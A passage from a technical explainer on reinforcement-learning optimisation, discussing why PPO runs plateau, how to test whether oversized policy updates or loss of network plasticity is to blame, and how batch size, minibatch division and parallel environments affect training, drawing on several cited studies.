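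The KL divergence is a better sign than the gradient norm. Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so its norm is a poor guide to how far the weights will move. The logged norm also depends on whether the code records it before or after clipping. Beukman and colleagues clipped gradients to a maximum norm of 0.5, which is common practice, so a norm logged after clipping could never exceed 0.5.

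The share of ratios outside the clipping range also takes little compute to measure. Hilton and colleagues say that a share far above 10% with one pass over the data, or above 20% with several, often means the learning rate is too high. If the share is far below 1%, they suggest collecting more data per round or using PPO-EWMA with an older reference.

None of these signs is conclusive, because a sampled gradient contains noise even at the optimum. In the simple problem, the gradient's typical length is 9.5 in the settled run with step 0.9, but it is still 3.0 with step 0.003, when the run is practically at the optimum. A converged run can therefore also have a flat return and updates that never stop.

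### The restart test

The decisive test is to resume training from a checkpoint on the plateau and change only the regularisation. Beukman and colleagues did this with 512 simulated, program-generated two-dimensional bodies. Each body has to reach a goal position, and the score is the success rate averaged over all 512. They ran every setting with five seeds.

They first trained an agent with a centre of mass of 16 until its performance levelled off, then continued from the checkpoint with a centre of mass of 256. The agent immediately began to improve and eventually did as well as agents trained with 256 from the start. When they instead switched an agent from 256 to 16, its performance dropped to the lower plateau of the agents that had used 16 throughout.

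The recovery counts against plasticity loss, the main rival explanation, in which a trained network becomes less able to learn from new data, because the same weights could learn again as soon as the steps were smaller. The reverse switch rules out the explanation that just any change of settings would have helped. It also shows that the plateau's level depends on the current step size, not on the agent's training history. Large, noisy updates degrade a good policy even when the network is still able to learn.

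In the simple problem, the fall is faster than the recovery. After a switch from 0.1 to 0.9, a single update raises the typical distance from 0.5 to 2.7. After the opposite switch, the distance takes about 15 updates to return from 4.5 to roughly 0.5.

Anyone repeating the test should also continue one copy of the run with unchanged settings, because loading a checkpoint can itself affect training, for instance if the file doesn't include the optimiser's momentum. Both copies need the same amount of new data, several seeds and the same fixed evaluation.

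| Unchanged copy | Copy with stronger regularisation | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Improves | The steps were too large for the data |
| Flat | Flat | Another cause, or the test was too short |
| Improves | Improves about equally | The run was not on a plateau, or the restart itself helped |

The test needs a long run because smaller steps take longer to show a gain. In the simple problem, after the step size is cut from 0.1 to 0.01, the part of the distance left over from the old setting takes about 34 updates to halve. The improvement will eventually end, since every fixed step size has its own floor on the distance. A second plateau at a higher level of performance is therefore expected and isn't evidence against the diagnosis.

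A successful restart shows that the steps were too large for the amount of data, so more data at the old step size should help too. Beukman and colleagues tested this in separate runs. They kept the number of minibatches fixed, varied their size from 4,096 to 65,536 transitions, and compared the agents after the same number of policy updates. With weak regularisation, small-batch agents did much worse than large-batch agents. The large-batch agents had used up to 16 times as much data by then, so the experiment shows that larger batches made the updates better, but not that they made better use of each transition.

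### Why tuning the learning rate did not repair the step

Lowering the learning rate makes a policy change more slowly by shrinking each gradient step in the inner loop. Beukman and colleagues tried five learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.003 for each centre of mass, both held constant and falling to zero over the run. With a centre of mass of 8, performance at the best learning rate was still well below that achieved with a better centre of mass. Roughly the same learning rate was best for every centre of mass. They conclude that the two settings affect different mechanisms and that one can't replace the other.

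A likely reason, which this experiment doesn't test, is that the learning rate affects everything the network learns from a batch, including the critic's predictions. A rate low enough to keep the total policy change small may mean the agent learns too little from each batch. The reference policy limits how far the policy moves but leaves the gradient steps at a useful size.

The conclusion is probably too strong as a general rule. Hilton and colleagues call the learning rate by far the most important setting to tune when batches are small. Beukman and colleagues themselves found that cutting the rate to a fifth in Kinetix avoided the early plateau, though training then took too long to be practical. The locomotion runs lasted a billion transitions, which puts very low learning rates at a disadvantage. The results show that the outer step can be too large even when the learning rate is well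 tuned, but they don't show that lowering the rate never helps.

### The data-to-divergence ratio

A measure that combines the amount of data with the size of the policy change makes it easier to compare setups. Beukman and colleagues propose the data-to-divergence ratio, the number of transitions used per unit of KL divergence from the data-collecting policy:

$$\text{DDR} = \frac{\text{transitions per policy update}}{\text{KL divergence per policy update}}.$$

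If an update uses 524,288 transitions and moves the policy by a KL divergence of 0.02, the ratio of transitions to KL divergence is about 26 million. If the same data moves the policy by 0.2, the ratio is about 2.6 million. The KL divergence has to be measured the same way in every run, because implementations differ in how they estimate and average it.

The simple problem suggests why this combination is useful. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. With *m* times the original data and a small step η, the mean squared movement per update is about 9η²/*m*, and the run settles at a mean squared distance of about 9η/(4*m*) from the optimum. Dividing the amount of data, *m*, by the squared movement gives *m*²/(9η²). Two setups with the same ratio have the same *m*/η, so they settle at the same distance. PPO doesn't follow this formula exactly,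 but the example shows how a run with large batches and large steps can settle at the same level as one with small batches and small steps.

In the locomotion task, Beukman and colleagues compared centres of mass from 8 to 8,192 at budgets from 100 million to 10 billion transitions. Performance suffered at both ends of the range. Agents with a low ratio plateaued early and gained little from a larger budget. Agents with a high ratio were still improving when their budget ran out.

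The best ratio rose with the budget, because a longer run leaves time for smaller and more reliable updates. This matches the table for the simple problem, where the best step shrank from 0.1 to 0.003 as the number of updates grew. Settings that performed best at 100 million transitions may therefore be a poor choice for 10 billion.

### The gradient noise scale

Researchers had already looked for a way to calculate how much data an update needs. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed the gradient noise scale:

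$$B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}.$$

*G* is the true gradient and |*G*|² is its squared length. Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples, and its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of their variances over all the network's weights. The noise scale, B_noise, is the batch size at which the noise in the averaged gradient is as large as the true gradient. Under simplifying assumptions, the best step with a batch of size *B* achieves a fraction 1/(1 + B_noise/*B*) of the improvement that the exact gradient allows. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half of that improvement, and a batch ten times as large achieves 91%.

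Nobody knows the true gradient, but measurements at two batch sizes are enough to estimate it. The expected squared length of a gradient averaged over *B* examples is

$$\mathbb{E}\,|G_B|^2 = |G|^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{B}.$$

Suppose the squared length is 10 with 1,000 examples and 3 with 8,000. The two equations give |*G*|² = 2 and tr(Σ) = 8,000, so the noise scale is 4,000. When training runs on several processors, the code can take the small-batch value from one processor and the large-batch value from the average over all processors, with almost no extra computation. Single measurements fluctuate a lot, so McCandlish and colleagues average the estimates of tr(Σ) and |*G*|² over many updates before dividing.

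Average noise scales were 1,000 to 20,000 frames in Atari games, about 300,000 in the one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and 24 million in the full game with teams of five. The noise scale is only an order-of-magnitude guide to the largest batch that still uses data efficiently. In the one-against-one game, that batch was about 3 million frames, ten times the measured noise scale.

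They also expected tasks with long time horizons to have larger noise scales. Wei, Pu and colleagues measured this for GRPO's gradient estimates in two simulated control tasks in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026). When they lengthened the episodes from 5 to 200 actions, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 episodes for a swinging pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for a running robot. They use a formula that converts the noise scale into the expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For an unbiased estimate with a noise scale of 4,032, the formula gives about 0.45 with a batch of 1,024 episodes and about 0.97 with 65,536.

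Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give indirect evidence for language models in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and recorded the gradient norm at different batch sizes $B$. From 512 to 8,192 answers, the norm fell almost in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$, as expected when the gradient is mostly noise. From 16,384 to 32,768 answers, it fell only to 0.82 of its value, whereas pure noise would have reduced it to 0.71. Putting the 0.82 ratio for these two batch sizes into the equation above gives a noise scale of around 30,000 answers. This is a rough estimate because the two norms come from separate runs with different learning rates.

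A noisy gradient doesn't necessarily harm training. Hilton and colleagues explain that training with small batches takes small, mostly random steps, and the noise cancels out over many updates. Li and colleagues found that models trained with batches of 512 to 8,192 answers learned about equally well per answer, as long as the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size. Runs with the two largest batch sizes needed 60% more answers than the reference run to reach the same accuracy.

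The noise scale usually grows during training because the true gradient shrinks as the agent approaches an optimum. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, Park (2026) observed the noise scale rising on ten Atari games while the policy changed less and less per update. A batch that was large enough at the start can therefore become too small later, even though no setting has changed.

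The noise scale alone is not a reliable substitute for the restart in diagnosing a plateau, because it can be misleadingly low when a run's steps are too large. In the simple problem, the noise scale of a settled run is 9/(4*D*), or (1 − η)/η, measured in multiples of the current batch. It is 99 with a step of 0.01 and only 0.11 with a step of 0.9. The run with a step of 0.9 has a low noise scale because it is stuck furthest from the optimum, where the slope is still steep. Taken at face value, its noise scale would suggest that the batch is nine times larger than necessary. McCandlish and colleagues found the same dependence on step size in real networks. When they cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the noise scale rose 16-fold in both an image classifier and a language model. They therefore recommend measuring the noise scale only in runs with a well-tuned learning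 rate.

### Where the analogy may fail

Beukman and colleagues limit their analysis to tasks with dense rewards, where a small change in the policy makes a small difference to the return. With sparse rewards, most small changes make no difference. In the simple problem, there is a slope that leads to the optimum from everywhere. A sparse-reward task is more like a flat plain with a single hole in it. Away from the hole the slope is zero, and more data only gives a more precise estimate of zero. For example, smaller steps would not have helped on the DELTA programming puzzles while every answer was failing.

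Noise can also be useful. Park argues that early in training, when the policy is still changing quickly, noise from small batches helps the agent explore and keeps it from committing to data that will soon be out of date. He therefore starts with small batches and enlarges them as the policy settles. A bowl has only one optimum, so this benefit can't appear there. On a landscape with several optima, large noisy steps might move a policy out of a poor optimum where smaller steps might leave it.

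The noise in the simple problem averages out to zero, but errors in a real advantage estimate may not. If every gradient in that problem contained the same constant error *b*, the run would settle around −*b*/2 instead of the optimum, whatever the step size and the amount of data. An inaccurate critic can cause such a bias. For the running robot, Wei and colleagues found that PPO's average gradient was less aligned with the true gradient than that of GRPO, which uses no critic. The misalignment was greatest when PPO relied most on the critic's predictions, and larger batches can't correct it. A plateau with this cause could persist in the restart test even though a better policy exists.

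Methods that learn from a replay buffer need separate treatment because the noise scale formula doesn't account for overfitting on old data. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) found that the best batch size for these methods gets smaller as the number of gradient steps per transition rises, which they attribute partly to this overfitting.

For language models, the evidence for this account is indirect. Beukman and colleagues note that Khatri and colleagues also reached higher asymptotes with larger batches, as the account predicts. But those were separate runs with different batch sizes, so they don't show whether a model already on a plateau would recover. Restarting a stalled model with smaller policy updates, and comparing it with a copy trained with the original settings, would test that directly.

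## Correcting the update size and using more parallel environments

If a stalled run improves after a restart with smaller policy changes, it needs a lasting correction. Four corrections require no additional simulators: a tighter clipping limit, an older reference policy, fewer passes over each batch and a lower learning rate. All four make the policy change more slowly but don't improve the data. Adding parallel environments takes more hardware but also gives each update more data.

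### Corrections that need no extra simulators

Tightening the clipping limit ε requires no extra computation, but it stops having an effect below a certain value because a single large gradient step can overshoot the limit. Beukman and colleagues note that with a high learning rate, all values of ε smaller than such a step have similar effects. Their agents learned even with ε = 0, and more passes over the data helped them, probably because of the optimiser's momentum.

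Using an older reference policy, as PPO-EWMA does, reduces this overshoot. Once a ratio has left the range, its transition contributes no further gradient until the slowly moving average has caught up with the current policy. This method needs more memory and computation, which made PPO training take 19% longer in Hilton and colleagues' implementation, including simulator time.

Halving the number of passes over each batch saves computation by halving the number of gradient steps, but the right number of passes depends on the clipping. Beukman and colleagues found that extra passes made weakly regularised agents plateau sooner, while strongly regularised agents learned slowly with only a few passes. Stronger regularisation partly offset the harm from too many passes, so it makes sense to tune the two together.

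Training can work with very few parallel environments if other settings are adjusted to match. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on 16 procedurally generated games with Phasic Policy Gradient, a relative of PPO, and cut the number of environments from 256 to 1 by a factor of four at a time. At each cut they lowered the learning rate, kept the reference policy's age constant as measured in transitions, and averaged the advantage-normalisation statistics over more batches. The final normalised scores with 256 environments and with one differed by only 0.052. When they left the learning rate unadjusted, training at the smallest batch sizes became highly unstable. These runs lasted 100 million transitions, so they don't show whether the same adjustments would prevent a plateau after billions.

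A run can also imitate more environments by collecting several batches with the same policy before training on them. This takes storage and a lot of time. Imitating 1,048,576 environments with 2,048 would require collecting 512 batches for every update.

### Why more environments affect both noise and step size

More environments put more transitions into each batch, which reduces the update noise.

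The effect on the step size comes from the reference policy. Ordinary PPO clips against the policy that collected the batch, so the reference changes once per batch, and clipping permits roughly the same movement per batch whatever the batch's size. Suppose a run with 256-step rollouts collects 268 million transitions. With 2,048 environments, these make up 512 batches, and the policy can move away from a new reference in each one. With 1,048,576 environments, they form a single batch, so the policy can move away from a reference only once. Hilton and colleagues explain that a larger batch makes the reference older, measured in transitions, and that this slows the policy's change.

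This argument is about movement per transition. The movement in a single update could grow, because a larger batch often comes with more gradient steps and clipping only loosely limits it. But when a run has levelled off, much of the movement is a response to noise, so more data per update reduces it. In the simple problem from the previous section, with a step of 0.1, quadrupling the data cuts the typical movement per update from 0.32 to 0.16.

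The slower change is a disadvantage in short runs. Practitioners have long noticed that more environments make training faster in wall-clock time but less efficient per transition. Beukman and colleagues attribute much of this lost efficiency to the hidden increase in regularisation. Someone who wants extra environments only for speed can use PPO-EWMA with a fixed centre of mass, which keeps the regularisation at its old level.

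### Three ways to divide the larger batch

A larger batch requires a choice about how to run the inner loop. The table shows the options for a locomotion run that increases from 2,048 to 8,192 environments and makes eight passes over each batch.

| | Minibatches | Transitions in each | Learning rate | Gradient steps per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 32 | 16,384 | 0.0003 | 256 |
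| More minibatches | 128 | 16,384 | 0.0003 | 1,024 |
| Larger minibatches | 32 | 65,536 | 0.0003 | 256 |
| Larger minibatches, scaled rate | 32 | 65,536 | 0.0006 | 256 |

The learning rate scales with the square root of the minibatch size, so quadrupling the minibatch doubles the rate. Plain gradient descent with noisy gradients would need four times the rate, because one step replaces four. Adam needs a smaller increase because it divides each gradient by its recent typical size. When noise makes up most of the gradient, quadrupling the minibatch halves that size, which doubles the useful part of the step. Doubling the learning rate supplies the remaining factor of two.

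Beukman and colleagues compared these options in the locomotion task while varying the number of environments. Changing only the number of minibatches, with the minibatch size and learning rate fixed, worked best. With this approach, the inner loop still takes one gradient step for every 2,048 transitions collected, but it is longer. When the minibatch size changed with the number of environments but the learning rate didn't, the runs with small minibatches performed worse.

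The drawback of adding minibatches instead of enlarging them is that gradient steps must run one after another, so small minibatches can leave a powerful GPU partly idle. This hardly mattered in the locomotion task, because the network was small and larger minibatches saved almost no time. The recommendation is therefore to start with more minibatches and enlarge them, using the square-root rule, only if the hardware is clearly underused.

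### The Isaac Gym test

How the batch is divided turned out to matter for an earlier claim that PPO can't make use of many environments. In *SAPG*, Singla, Agarwal and Pathak (2024) trained simulated robot hands, some mounted on an arm, to grasp, throw and turn objects. They used 24,576 parallel environments in Isaac Gym, a GPU-based simulator. PPO's performance stopped rising beyond a certain batch size. They argued that a policy samples most of its actions close to their mean, so with that many environments most of the data is nearly duplicated.

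The proposed method, SAPG, divides the environments among six policies and lets one of them learn from the data of all the others. On a task in which a robot hand has to lift an object and hold it at a target, SAPG averaged 35.7 successes per episode after 20 billion transitions, compared with 1.25 for PPO.

Singla and colleagues had also set the minibatch size to four times the number of environments, or 98,304. In the tasks with an arm, each environment contributed 16 steps, for a batch of 393,216 transitions. This batch splits into only four minibatches, so two passes over it give eight gradient steps per update.

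Beukman and colleagues reran the code, changing only the minibatch size. They restored it to 16,384, the simulator's default for several tasks, which gives 24 minibatches and 48 gradient steps. Over ten billion transitions, PPO did much better on all the tasks they tested and came closer to SAPG, which also improved.

Duplicated data can't explain this improvement, because the number of environments and the way the policy samples its actions stayed the same. Much of what looked like a limit of PPO came from an inner loop with too few steps, minibatches that were too large, or both (the test changed the two together). SAPG kept some advantage, so duplication may still account for part of the gap. The test supports the advice on minibatches, but it can't show whether more environments help, because their number was fixed. On that question, Beukman and colleagues have only a preliminary Isaac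 Gym result, in which one of the hand tasks reached a higher final level with more environments.

### Kinetix with a million environments

The main evidence for adding environments comes from Kinetix. In each level, the agent controls motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. It gets a small reward for reducing the distance between the two shapes, so it gets feedback well before its first success. Levels come in three sizes, based on how many objects they can contain, and Beukman and colleagues trained separate agents for each size.

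The experiments in *Kinetix* had stopped at five billion transitions, with scores on hand-made test levels generally rising throughout. Beukman and colleagues ran the same configuration, with 2,048 environments, for longer. On their fixed set of randomly sampled levels, performance plateaued before ten billion transitions and then declined.

Adding environments postponed the plateau and raised the final performance. For the small levels, 65,536 environments seemed to be enough. The gains were larger on the large levels, which are more varied and difficult. The biggest runs used 1,048,576 environments on 128 GPUs and were still improving at a trillion transitions. On the 74 hand-made levels, the results were much noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

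Each setting had only three seeds because the runs required so much compute. The runs with fewer environments also ended after far fewer transitions, since they would have needed far more time to collect as much experience. No baseline run reached a trillion transitions, so the comparison depends on the assumption that an agent already in decline would not have recovered later.

The biggest run departed from the recommended recipe. With 512 times as many environments, it should have had 512 times as many minibatches, or 16,384 instead of 32. The existing code could not create more minibatches than there were environments on each GPU, which was 8,192. Even 8,192 minibatches would have been slow, because each GPU would have processed only the 256 transitions of a single environment at every gradient step, leaving most of its capacity unused.

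Beukman and colleagues settled on 1,024 minibatches. Each was 16 times the original size, so they multiplied the learning rate by four. With 8,192 minibatches, the agent learned slightly more per transition, but the difference shrank as training went on, and 1,024 gave the best performance for the time spent. With the original 32 minibatches, each holding 8.4 million transitions, training with a million environments performed significantly worse, and on the large levels it ran out of GPU memory.

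### Where the compute went

The table compares the baseline with the largest run. In both, each environment contributes 256 steps to an update.

| | 2,048 environments | 1,048,576 environments |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions per update | 524,288 | 268,435,456 |
| Gradient steps per update | 256 | 8,192 |
| Transitions compared | 10 billion | 1 trillion |
| Policy updates | about 19,000 | about 3,700 |
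| Gradient steps in total | 4.9 million | 31 million |

The large run collected a hundred times as much experience as the baseline had at ten billion transitions, but replaced its policy only a fifth as often. Nearly all the additional compute went into making each update more accurate. If all transitions were independent, 512 times as many would reduce the random error about 23-fold. (They aren't, since successive steps in a level resemble each other, so the real reduction is smaller.)

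The baseline had already made plenty of updates when it stopped improving. By a trillion transitions it would have made 1.9 million, each as noisy as those already making the policy worse. This is the clearest case so far of an unchanged setup wasting compute, because the same transitions were useful when the run grouped them into fewer updates.

The large run would have been a poor choice for a small budget because it had made only 37 updates by ten billion transitions. The number of environments should therefore depend on how long the run will last, as the best data-to-divergence ratio does.

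### What else changed between the Kinetix runs

The large run differed from the baseline in its curriculum as well as its number of environments. With more GPUs available, the curriculum searched through about four million candidate levels at a time instead of 12,288, and kept 8,192 useful ones instead of 1,024. Beukman and colleagues tested whether this additional filtering could explain the result by applying it to agents with 8,192 environments, with and without the larger store of levels. These agents still plateaued.

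Two other ablations kept 8,192 environments but made the policy change more slowly. PPO-EWMA with a high centre of mass performed better than the unmodified run and levelled off later. The run with a fifth of the learning rate, mentioned earlier, also avoided the early plateau. Both results suggest that oversized steps caused much of the problem, because neither change gave the agent more data per update.

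The experiments don't separate the effect of less noise from the effect of more varied tasks. Half of the environments run randomly generated levels, so the large run trains on about 524,000 of them at once and the baseline on about 1,000. Beukman and colleagues accept that this variety also contributed to the improvement. The gain from extra environments could be smaller in a simulator where every copy runs the same task.

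### More environments or longer rollouts

Running each environment for longer before an update also enlarges the batch. Mayor, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared this with adding environments in *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, using PPO on ten Atari games and training for 100 million transitions with five seeds per setting. With the batch fixed at 1,024 transitions, agents trained with 128 environments running for 8 steps per update scored higher and visited a wider range of game states than those trained with 8 environments running for 128 steps.

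The total amount of data and the number of updates were the same in this comparison, so the gain must have come from the composition of the batch. Consecutive frames of one game are very similar, so 128 short stretches contain more independent information than 8 long ones. With shorter rollouts, the advantage estimate has to rely on the critic's prediction for everything after the last step, but in these games the additional variety outweighed this drawback.

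When Mayor and colleagues let the batch grow, both approaches improved performance, and adding environments again helped more. Doubling the number of passes over each batch from four to eight lowered performance, but using twice as many environments fully made up for the loss. This fits the explanation that too many gradient steps on too little data push the policy too far. Adding environments was also the better approach in three Isaac Gym tasks and two procedurally generated games.

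*Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) reports a related comparison for simulated agents that have to keep a cost below a limit. Over eight seeds, rewards tended to rise with batch size, whether the larger batch came from running about 2,000 environments for longer or from running more environments for ten steps each.

### Environments that all restart together

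Extra environments add little if they all collect the same kind of data. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) studies a common cause of this. Suppose a robot has 100 steps to stack one cube on another, and each rollout lasts 25 steps. If all environments start together, the first batch contains only steps 1 to 25, when the arm is still reaching for the cube. The next batch contains only steps 26 to 50, and after four updates the cycle starts again.

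Adding environments doesn't help here, because they only supply more examples of the stage already in the batch. The network learns about one part of the task at a time and partly forgets the others before they appear again.

Starting the environments at different points in the episode fixes this, because every batch then covers all stages. In this example, four groups with starting points 25 steps apart would be enough. Bharthulwar and colleagues measured how long PPO needed to reach a 70% success rate. With synchronised restarts, training on a cube-stacking task stopped getting faster at about 1,024 environments, and training on a task in which a humanoid robot carries a box became much slower at 6,144. With staggered restarts, training time kept falling across the whole range they tested, up to more than 6,000 environments.

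The benefit of staggering restarts depends on rollout length. In the cube-stacking task, the final reward with 8-step rollouts was 0.74 with staggering and 0.62 without. With 16 steps it was 0.72 for both, and with 32 steps the synchronised version did slightly better, at 0.79 against 0.75. These figures come from three seeds. Staggering made no difference to a walking humanoid either, because the robots fall at unpredictable times and their restarts soon desynchronise anyway. Kinetix should also be fairly safe from the problem, since a level ends as soon as the shapes touch. Synchronised restarts are easy to fix, so they are worth checking for before concluding that a task can't use more environments.

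### Evidence that larger batches can hurt

Park's results seem to contradict the Kinetix experiment. He trained PQN, a form of Q-learning that uses parallel environments and no replay buffer, on ten Atari games for 20 million transitions, with three seeds. All runs used 128 environments, and he changed the batch size by changing the rollout length.

With the standard network, scores did not consistently rise or fall with batch size. A batch of 8,192 transitions beat the default of 4,096 on eight games, but a batch of 2,048 beat the default on nine. With larger networks, large batches lowered scores more often. Increasing the batch from 4,096 to 16,384 transitions lowered the score on seven of the ten games for a network with 10 added layers, and on six for one with 20. Park's scores tend to support his conclusion that large fixed batches degrade performance at every network size, but there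 are several exceptions.

His alternative is adaptive batch scaling, the schedule of growing batches mentioned earlier. After every 50 updates, the algorithm takes 2,048 recent states and measures the share in which the agent's preferred action has changed. The next rollouts last 16 steps if the share is 95% or more, and 64 steps if it is 5% or less. In between, the length depends on the logarithm of the share, so a change in 22% of the states gives 40 steps.

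With the standard network, this schedule beat all three fixed batch sizes on seven of the ten games, but in every case its interval overlapped that of the best fixed size. The gains were clearer for the larger networks. On Frostbite, for example, the network with 10 added layers scored 1.76 with adaptive batches and about 0.6 with either fixed size (a human player scores 1).

However, the schedule changes the number of passes over each batch as well as the batch size. Park increases the passes in proportion to the rollout length to keep the number of gradient steps per transition constant, so lengthening rollouts from 16 to 64 steps quadruples the passes. Some of the improvement over large fixed batches may come from these additional gradient steps.

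### How far the results can be reconciled

Differences in run length explain much of the disagreement. One update of the large Kinetix run uses 13 times as much experience as Park's agents saw in their entire training. At 20 million transitions, increasing the batch from 4,096 to 16,384 cuts the number of updates from about 4,900 to 1,200, and an agent that is still learning quickly needs those extra updates. The simple problem showed the same pattern, with large steps best after 30 updates and small steps best after 3,000.

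The stage of training matters for the same reason. Park agrees with Beukman and colleagues that a policy near its best performance needs more data per update than one early in training. The Kinetix run used enormous batches from the first update, which was probably wasteful early on. Beukman and colleagues call adaptive batch sizes a promising next step and cite Park's work as an example.

The benefit of more environments also depends on the algorithm. When Mayor and colleagues repeated their Atari experiments with PQN, additional environments hardly improved its scores, although they had clearly helped PPO on the same games. They suspect the loss function explains the difference. PQN learns to predict the value of each action and doesn't clip against an earlier policy, so a larger batch can reduce noise but can't limit how far the policy moves by making the reference policy older. Consistent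 with this, Park found that PPO improved on all four simulated robots he tried when its batches could grow from 1,024 to as many as 8,192 transitions.

The inner loop is the least explored difference. Park's settings list four minibatches per pass for every batch size, so his larger batches had larger minibatches at an unchanged learning rate. If the number of passes also stayed at two, the agents with the largest batch took only about 9,800 gradient steps, compared with 39,000 for the default. Oversized minibatches also hurt PPO's performance in Isaac Gym and Kinetix. Splitting Park's largest batch into 16 minibatches of 1,024 transitions, instead of four of 4,096, would show how much of the harm came from the batch size and how much from how he divided the batch.

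## Testing whether the network has lost its ability to learn

If a stalled run doesn't recover with smaller policy changes, its network may have lost plasticity, meaning it learns less from new data than a fresh network would. In that case, more compute won't help much, because the network can no longer turn new experience into a better policy.

The clearest demonstration comes from image recognition. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of object in photographs. The tasks didn't get harder, so a lasting fall in accuracy had to come from the network. Early in the series, accuracy on new photographs reached 88%. By the 2,000th task, networks trained in the ordinary way did little better than a linear model, and some did worse.

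### A score for the ability to learn

A reinforcement-learning run offers no such series of equally hard tasks, so researchers give a copy of the network a separate fitting problem. They measure the share of the error that it removes in *T* gradient steps:

$$\text{plasticity} = \frac{L_0 - L_T}{L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the error before training and $L_T$ the error afterwards. A fresh network of the same design provides the baseline.

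In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) set each target to the network's current output plus the sine of a random angle. The average squared sine is 0.5, so every network starts with about the same error, whatever it has learned before. A fresh network that reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.1 scores 0.8, while a trained network that only reduces it to 0.4 scores 0.2.

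Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, instead trained copies of each checkpoint to imitate a randomly initialised network. They recorded the error that remained after this training, which they call capacity loss.

### How a network loses plasticity

One cause of a network losing its ability to learn is that its targets keep changing. In Q-learning, the target for a transition is the reward plus the discounted value that the network itself predicts for the next state, so the targets change whenever the network does. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that the number of inactive units in an image classifier fell during training with fixed labels, but jumped each time they reshuffled the labels. A game-playing agent trained on a fixed dataset also accumulated inactive units, but not when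 its targets were fixed as well. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing data.

Most of these networks use the ReLU activation function, which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If an update makes a unit's input negative in every state, its output and gradient are both zero, and gradient descent stops changing its incoming weights. Sokar and colleagues divide each unit's average absolute output by the average for its layer, and call the unit dormant if the result is at or below a threshold such as 0.1. In their agents, dormant units mostly stayed dormant, and removing them didn't affect the score. A different activation function reduced the problem only slightly.

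The remaining units can also become too similar. The outputs of the last hidden layer are the network's features, and their rank is the number of independent directions they use. Moalla and colleagues count the directions needed to capture 99% of the features' variation. Suppose the singular values, which measure the strength of each direction, are 10, 1 and 0.5. Their squares are 100, 1 and 0.25, so the first direction captures 98.8% of the total and the first two capture 99.8%, which makes the rank 2. A policy whose features have a very low rank can't tell many states apart.

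Weights also tend to grow. Dohare and colleagues found that they grew steadily in PPO agents and that keeping them small often preserved plasticity. A likely reason is that the Adam optimiser takes steps of roughly constant size, which change a large weight by a smaller fraction.

*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that shrinks the gradient in algorithms with a replay buffer. After *k* episodes, the newest episode makes up only 1/*k* of the buffer, or 0.1% after 1,000 episodes. If the network already fits the older data, only the new episode contributes much gradient. The paper's formula also has a term for moving targets, which need not shrink, so the total gradient doesn't have to vanish. PPO avoids this dilution because it discards each batch after use.

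An agent can also overfit its earliest data, a problem that Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues named the primacy bias in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They demonstrated an extreme case with a simulated four-legged robot and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer. One agent made 100,000 updates on its first 100 transitions, then trained normally, and still hadn't recovered almost a million transitions later.

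### Comparing the network with a fresh one

The first test is to train a fresh network on the data that the stalled network has failed to learn from. Nikishin and colleagues did this with a SAC agent that made nine updates per transition and performed poorly. They gave its replay buffer to a fresh agent with the same settings. The new agent's return rose quickly towards the best achievable, so the data was good enough but the first agent couldn't learn from it.

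Sokar and colleagues made a similar comparison with fixed targets. They took a network that had many dormant units after training with DQN, a Q-learning algorithm for Atari games, and trained it to copy a much better agent. The network's performance got worse during this training, while a fresh network given the same task kept improving.

PPO keeps no replay buffer, so the test needs a large batch of fresh rollouts. The trained network and a newly initialised one should learn the same targets from this batch, with the same number of steps and a new optimiser for each. Targets from the task itself, such as observed returns, are more informative than random ones, which may require something the run never needs. If the trained network does clearly worse, it has lost plasticity for those targets. Showing that this loss caused the plateau requires an intervention in the run itself.

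### Resetting some of the layers

A reset replaces the weights of some or all layers with new random values, after which training continues on the data already collected. Nikishin and colleagues reset the last of five layers in SPR, an algorithm for Atari games, every 20,000 steps. Its average score over 26 games rose from 0.38 to 0.48. For SAC, they reset the whole network every 200,000 steps, which raised the average return on simulated control tasks from 501 to 656. (Both averages leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.)

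The gain from resets was largest for agents that made many updates per transition, and exceeded 100% for SAC with 32 updates. On a task that SAC already solved reliably, resets caused only brief drops in performance. Keeping the replay buffer was essential, because a new network can relearn from it within a few thousand steps. Periodically emptying the buffer severely hurt performance.

If a run improves after a reset and an untouched copy doesn't, the old weights were limiting it. This doesn't prove that the network had lost plasticity, because resets fix other problems too. For example, Nikishin and colleagues used resets to rescue agents whose value estimates had grown far too large. Old optimiser statistics are a less likely explanation, since resetting them made almost no difference in their experiments.

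A reset is a poor test for PPO, which has no replay buffer from which the new layers could relearn. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) found that PPO's performance on a simulated ant collapsed after resets. If a PPO agent does badly after a reset, the reason may just be that the reset erased its policy.

### What unit activity and feature rank can show

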